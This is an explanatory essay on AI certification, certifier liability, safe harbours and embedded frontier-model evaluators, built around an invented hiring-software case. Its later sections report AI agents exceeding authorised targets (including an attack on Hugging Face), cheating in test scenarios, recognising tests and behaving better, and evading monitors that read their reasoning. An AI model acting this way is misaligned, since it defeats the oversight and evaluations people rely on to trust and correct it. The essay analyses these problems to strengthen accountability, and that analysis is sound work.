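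In November Workday asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company describing itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argued that employers switch on and configure the features themselves. A lawyer quoted by Sellers says that the federal employment discrimination agency holds employers liable for their vendors' mistakes, even if the vendor advertises its product as free of bias.

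**As evidence of care.** If Hazel sued Alder for negligence, Alder could use its certificate to show that it had assigned responsibility for risks and tested its software every quarter. Hazel's lawyer could reply that the auditors never tested the software themselves and that Alder knew about the ratio. The certificate would help Alder less against a discrimination claim based on unequal results, because that kind of claim doesn't depend on how careful the firm was.

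Sellers cites Stanford University research finding that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit of its overall results and still systematically screen out Black applicants. Averaging is one way this could happen. If a tool advances 60% of men and 40% of women at one employer, and the reverse at another of the same size, its combined rates are equal, but women who applied to the first employer would still have a grievance.

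ISO/IEC 42001 requires firms to keep the kind of documents that could help Hazel, but a court might not let her have all of them. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. Workday had mentioned the testing in a fact sheet, but the judge held that it did not give up the privilege by doing so outside the lawsuit.

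The judge also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand. Some companies the applicants had subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday instead. The applicants did win access to government filings about Workday's own workforce. Workday hires with the same AI tools, so those filings could show what it knew about differences between groups.

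Some records may never have existed. In an earlier order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered a request for data on the group membership of people in Workday's evaluation data. Workday said it had no such data, and the court accepted this.

Hazel would probably have a better chance of obtaining Alder's quarterly tests, because Alder ran them as part of its ordinary management and showed them to auditors. Privilege does not usually cover ordinary business records. Certification could therefore expose some testing that a firm would otherwise leave to its lawyers. But a firm could run simple tests for its auditors and more thorough ones for its lawyers. Maatman and colleagues, who write for the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies to have lawyers direct bias testing to preserve the privilege.

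A court could also examine the certification body's files. The rulebook lets the body disclose confidential information when the law requires it, although the body must normally notify the client. The files should include the audit reports and the auditors' reasons for choosing their sample.

### When the certifier breaks its own promise

A certificate is also a public claim, and a false claim can break consumer protection law even if certification is voluntary. TRUSTe, which issued the web privacy seals that Edelman studied, told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, it skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.

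The agency also accused TRUSTe of misrepresenting its status. TRUSTe had supplied clients with wording that described it as a non-profit, and it did not make them change that wording after it became a for-profit company in 2008, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Privacy Seal Provider Settles with FTC over Misrepresentation Charges*.

TRUSTe settled in November 2014 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to pay $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). That is less than $200 for each recheck it allegedly missed. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The order prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes.

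The case concerned what TRUSTe said about its own work, so it did not depend on whether any certified website had mistreated its visitors. A regulator could bring a similar case against an AI certification body that promised annual audits and failed to do them. If the body audited Alder every year and accepted the ratio of 0.7 each time, it would have kept its promise, and this kind of case would not help Hazel.

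Alder can truthfully advertise that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But if it told employers that auditors had found its software free of bias, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. Hazel could report the claim to the FTC, which would decide whether to act.

### When the certifier is liable for the harm

The longest legal fight over a certifier's liability concerns breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with industrial silicone, which was cheaper and more dangerous than the medical gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before the product left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews.

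Unlike the AI schemes, this certification was compulsory. EU law required an approved private company, called a notified body, to assess the manufacturer before it could sell the implants. PIP's notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) states that the company's role was to verify the procedures of the manufacturer, PIP, and not to test the finished implants. PIP showed the auditors manufacturing instructions and batch records that described the declared gel, and hid any evidence of the undeclared one. TÜV Rheinland suspended the certificates in March 2010, as soon as the fraud came to light. Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that the French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers and recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of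 the fraud.

TÜV Rheinland still faced civil claims even though it was a victim itself. In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered it to pay about $3,300 to each woman in the case. An appeal court cleared it two years later, so hundreds of women had to pay the money back, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

Meanwhile, a German patient's claim had reached the EU Court of Justice. In February 2017 the court ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records. But if they have evidence that a device may not comply, they must take all necessary steps to meet their obligations. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, points out that the court was clarifying the certifier's role more than deciding whether TÜV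 Rheinland was liable. The court left liability to national courts.

German and French courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim in June 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had no reason to suspect the implants. In October 2018 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ordered a retrial of the case that the appeal court had dismissed (Hielard and Taix, 2018).

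According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the French court held that the auditors, who said they had checked PIP's records of raw materials, should have investigated further. They might then have noticed that PIP bought far too little of the declared gel for the number of implants it sold, which meant it had to be filling some of them with something else.

French appeal courts still disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability in 2021, and in May 2023 the Cour de cassation quashed all or part of three of their judgments. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, describe two further rulings in 2024, 14 years after the fraud was discovered. The court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, which could have exposed the defect.

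Under both countries' rulings, a certifier's liability depends heavily on what it had reason to suspect. An AI auditor might see a comparable warning if a release log listed 40 versions of a model but the firm could produce only ten impact assessments. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* adds that the client's fraud may be no defence if a thorough inspection could have uncovered it. Tying liability to suspicion can tempt auditors to examine fewer records, because they will then find fewer warnings. Minimum requirements for what auditors must examine would reduce that temptation.

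Hazel would have a weaker claim than the women with PIP implants. The French court derived the certifier's duty to patients from EU medical device law, and no comparable law governs those who issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Under the rulebook, the certified firm is responsible for meeting the standard, and the certification body is responsible only for basing its decision on enough evidence.

Hazel also lost a job opportunity, and courts are generally more reluctant to make a stranger pay for purely financial losses than for physical injuries. She never relied on the certificate and may not have known it existed. An employer that chose Alder because of the certificate and later had to compensate applicants could make a better case.

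Hazel's position is stronger in one respect. PIP deceived its auditors, whereas Alder showed its auditors the 0.7 ratio, so Hazel would not have to argue that they should have discovered it. She would still have to show that they should have objected to it, even though Alder broke no limit in the standard.

### Do safe harbours reward care or paperwork?

A safe harbour protects firms that follow a named standard, so it can reduce what Hazel can win. Supporters can argue that this rewards careful firms and encourages others to use standards. Critics can answer that it may protect a firm that complied only formally. Either can be right, depending on how legislators write the rule.

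Suppose Alder expects discrimination claims to cost it 100. A certificate based only on paperwork would cost 20 and leave the bias unchanged. Actually testing and repairing the system, including the certificate, would cost 60 and cut the expected claims to 50. The table shows Alder's total cost under different rules.

| Rule | Do nothing | Paperwork only | Real testing and repairs | Cheapest choice |
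|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | 100 | 120 | 110 | Do nothing |
| A certificate blocks all claims | 100 | 20 | 60 | Paperwork only |
| Proof of testing and repairs blocks all claims | 100 | 120 | 60 | Real testing and repairs |

The last rule gives Alder a reason to improve its software that it would not otherwise have. But under this rule, applicants whom the improved software still treats unfairly get nothing.

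Legislators can reduce that drawback by removing only the penalties and leaving compensation in place. Suppose 60 of the original 100 would be penalties and 40 compensation. If Alder did real testing and repairs, it would pay 60 for the work and 20 in compensation. The total of 80 is still less than the 100 it would pay for doing nothing, and the applicants would keep their claims.

The standard itself also has to address the harm. Proof that Alder followed ISO/IEC 42001 would be weak evidence that it had repaired its software, since the standard let it accept 0.7. A defence for hiring claims could instead require the firm to measure selection rates, investigate large differences and correct those it cannot justify. Shielding firms from the results of their own audits is riskier, as Potoski and Prakash found that this was associated with worse compliance.

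If a certificate counts towards the defence, someone also has to check the certifier. One of TRUSTe's seals was for a safe harbour under the federal law on children's online privacy. EPIC's *FTC Fines TRUSTe, Privacy Certification Company* (2014) notes that the settlement required TRUSTe to send the FTC a detailed annual account of its rechecks under that programme. Without such a check, a certifier that skipped its audits could leave people with neither a claim nor the protection that was supposed to replace it.

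A safe harbour could even help Hazel obtain evidence if the law required Alder to prove its defence. Workday kept its bias tests private partly because it had mentioned them only outside the lawsuit. A firm that relies on its tests in court generally has to let the other side examine them, so Alder could not claim the defence without showing Hazel's lawyer its test results.

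## Can certification keep up with AI systems that change quickly?

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company could release a model and its successor between an auditor's annual visits.

Updates also affect firms that build on someone else's AI. Suppose Birch, the invented vendor with the fairer software, adds an outside supplier's language model to read CVs. Birch passes its audit in January, when its software advances women at 0.96 times the rate of men. At the start of March the supplier replaces the model and the ratio falls to 0.75, although Birch has changed nothing. If the software screens 1,000 women a month and advances half of the men, about 105 fewer women advance each month, or 1,050 by the next January audit.

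Real updates can change behaviour even more. After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Customers who switched models benefited, but another update could make behaviour worse.

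### Three answers to the timing problem

A certification body can certify how a firm handles updates instead of certifying the product, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. A model change then adds no audit cost. But the firm decides which changes are significant enough to need a new assessment. Under a looser procedure, the releases that counted against Birch in its first audit might have been acceptable. Birch also can't assess a change it doesn't know about, so its contract would have to require the supplier to announce updates or keep the old version available for a while.

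A stricter scheme could require a new test after each major change. This would give buyers evidence about the version they use, but it would cost vendors much more. If a full test costs 20,000 and Birch makes 12 major changes a year, it pays 240,000 instead of 20,000. Small vendors would struggle to pay, and any vendor would have a reason to call a change minor or postpone a useful repair. Testing at fixed intervals, as AIUC-1 does every quarter, makes the cost predictable but leaves changes untested until the next round.

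The scheme also has to define a change broadly enough to include changes to an AI agent's harness, the software that gives its model tools and instructions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A rule that required new tests only when the model changed would not cover a new harness.

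Continuous monitoring can catch unannounced changes because it uses results from real applicants, but it takes time. If the software advances 50% of men and 40% of women, about 200 applicants of each sex have to pass through before a gap of that size reaches the usual threshold for ruling out chance. An employer with 50 of each a month would wait four months. Birch could get an answer sooner by pooling data from all its customers, but the combined results could hide a problem at one employer.

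For agents, the monitor may itself be an AI model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses one to find cheating in its tests. AISI defines cheating as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules prohibit. The monitor reads the full record of a model's reasoning and actions. AISI checked it against examples that people had identified, but still treats the results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. A firm that relied on such a monitor would also need people to investigate the alerts.

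Other industries require reporting after approval. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where operators must report incidents, and with medicines, where authorities track harmful effects after sale. They find no general requirement in the United States that companies monitor AI systems in use. Without such a requirement, a voluntary scheme depends on the firm to collect the data and disclose unfavorable results.

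Combining the three would probably work best for a product like Birch's. The yearly audit would check that monitoring worked and that staff acted on its alerts. An unexplained shift in the ratio or a new underlying model would trigger a full test. The certificate would also need to state which version was tested and when, so that an employer could see when it was out of date.

### When a model recognises the test

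More frequent testing helps only if a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Some models show signs of detecting that they are being tested, such as mentioning it in their written reasoning, and may behave better as a result.

In its November 2026 system card (a safety report), OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes the findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which is a problem for continuous monitoring as well as for testing.

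A small calculation shows how this can mislead a certifier. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of tasks in ordinary use, but in only 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

A scheme with a 3% limit would pass it. If the next version recognises 95% of tests but is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1.45%. The developer could report that violations had nearly halved, although users would see no improvement.

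The figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for GPT-6.2 Astra. A good score can also reflect a real improvement. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned that the absence of observed failures did not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

This matters much less for a conventional ranking model, because Birch can test one with old application records that the software can't distinguish from new ones. Agents built on a general-purpose model are harder to test, because a simulated office or an unusually tempting opportunity to cheat can reveal that the situation is a test. Assessors can make their scenarios more realistic or study records from actual use, but they need the company's help to get those records.

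Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two more reasons testing the finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company before it goes on sale, and many risks depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development.

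### How much measured conduct varies

Even with these limits, tests show differences that a management certificate doesn't. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 scenarios where AI agents can cheat on a task.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
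| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One of the two Google models cheated almost eight times as often as the other. A certificate for Google's management would be the same for both, so a buyer couldn't use it to tell them apart. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is less informative. OpenAI's model cheated least, although Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and OpenAI does not list one. Two companies are too few to show whether certification helps, and OpenAI's low score may be partly due to its model's ability to recognise tests.

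A buyer comparing these models to use as agents would learn much more from Gray Swan's tracker than from the developers' certificates. The tracker is also easier to keep current, since Gray Swan can add a new model without waiting for its developer's next audit. But its scenarios measure one kind of misconduct, and a company choosing hiring software would need different tests.

### Evaluators inside the company

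In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help criminals or competitors. So it gives evaluators deep access and has them report their evidence and conclusions.

Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, now work at Anthropic using its equipment. According to EconoTimes, they have similar access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories.

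METR had already criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey about the use of a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who found a comparable fault would record it in a confidential report.

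The right to redact mattered a great deal in METR's November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR reported that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the important evidence it could not discuss.

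Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The later study dealt with how Anthropic builds its models, and competitors would learn more from those details.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full November report. On 4 December, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter of the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, pointing out that a company can keep information from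 the public without keeping it from Parliament.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject and terms.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says its staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. They can see raw reasoning from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes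 no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

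Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised OpenAI's restrictions on assessors in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

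The table puts both arrangements through the four-part accountability test and adds the powers to publish, redact and refuse.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask the firm to explain itself? | Six METR employees | Staff of the four organisations, each on an agreed subject |
| What must the firm show? | Internal tools and information, much as its own risk teams see them | Selected models, records and staff |
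| Who judges the answer? | METR | The assessors; an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also receives Transluce's full findings |
| What follows if it is bad? | Publication, and possibly public or political pressure | Publication within the agreed limits, or an appeal to executives and the committee |
| Who may publish? | METR | The assessors, though Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
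| Who may redact? | Anthropic, within set categories that it interprets | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information |
| Who may refuse? | Anthropic can deny outsiders the full evidence | OpenAI can refuse staff, further access or confirmation of what employees said |

Both arrangements do better than a management certificate on the first two questions, and outsiders can read the reasons as well as the verdict. The last step is weaker, because a certification body can withdraw a certificate, whereas METR can only publish its criticism and hope that customers, legislators or the company's own managers respond. Neither arrangement helps a rejected job applicant, because both address the risks of the most powerful models rather than fairness in hiring.

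Evaluators' independence is unsettled too. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its other evaluators, and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on the minimum conditions under which evaluators work, is a partial answer. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

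### Grading how hard somebody looked

Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditor had. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, would assign each audit of a leading AI developer one of four AI Assurance Levels.

At AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, much as outside testers already do. At AAL-4, the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. At the levels in between, auditors get progressively more time and access and rely less on what the company tells them.

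The levels measure confidence in the audit's findings, so an audit could reach a high level even if it found that a company's safeguards were poor. A buyer would therefore need to know both the finding and the level. Transluce's six-week pilot would fall near the bottom of this scale. METR's work at Anthropic probably ranks higher, but readers who can't see the redacted evidence have to take more of it on trust than METR did.

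Grades like these could also improve ordinary certificates. An employer can't tell from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whether the auditors examined four release records or forty. High levels would be expensive, though, and a small vendor of hiring software could hardly accommodate permanent auditors. Retesting after each major change would be more realistic for such firms.

### Commitments that a company can withdraw

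Voluntary commitments may change as quickly as the technology. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, because the least careful developers would set the pace.

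The argument has some force, since a pause by one company does not stop the rest. But competitors were always likely to keep going, and the promise was valuable to outsiders because it did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate did not prevent the change. The standard lets a firm weaken its own policy if the right managers approve and the firm still meets the other requirements.

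In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitment. Bovens would count such criticism as a consequence, though it did not lead Anthropic to restore the commitment.

Companies can also refuse a particular test. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Five weeks later it announced METR's access, which it had also been free to refuse.

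A company can also choose to be more cautious than it has promised. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records an MP's question about a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model, though the minister's reply did not confirm any such decision. If Anthropic did pause, it could also decide when to resume. White's letter notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants legislation to include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such a limit would bind Anthropic's competitors too, and Anthropic could not escape it by revising its own policy. Illinois has moved toward binding rules by requiring audits from 2028 whether or not developers consent.
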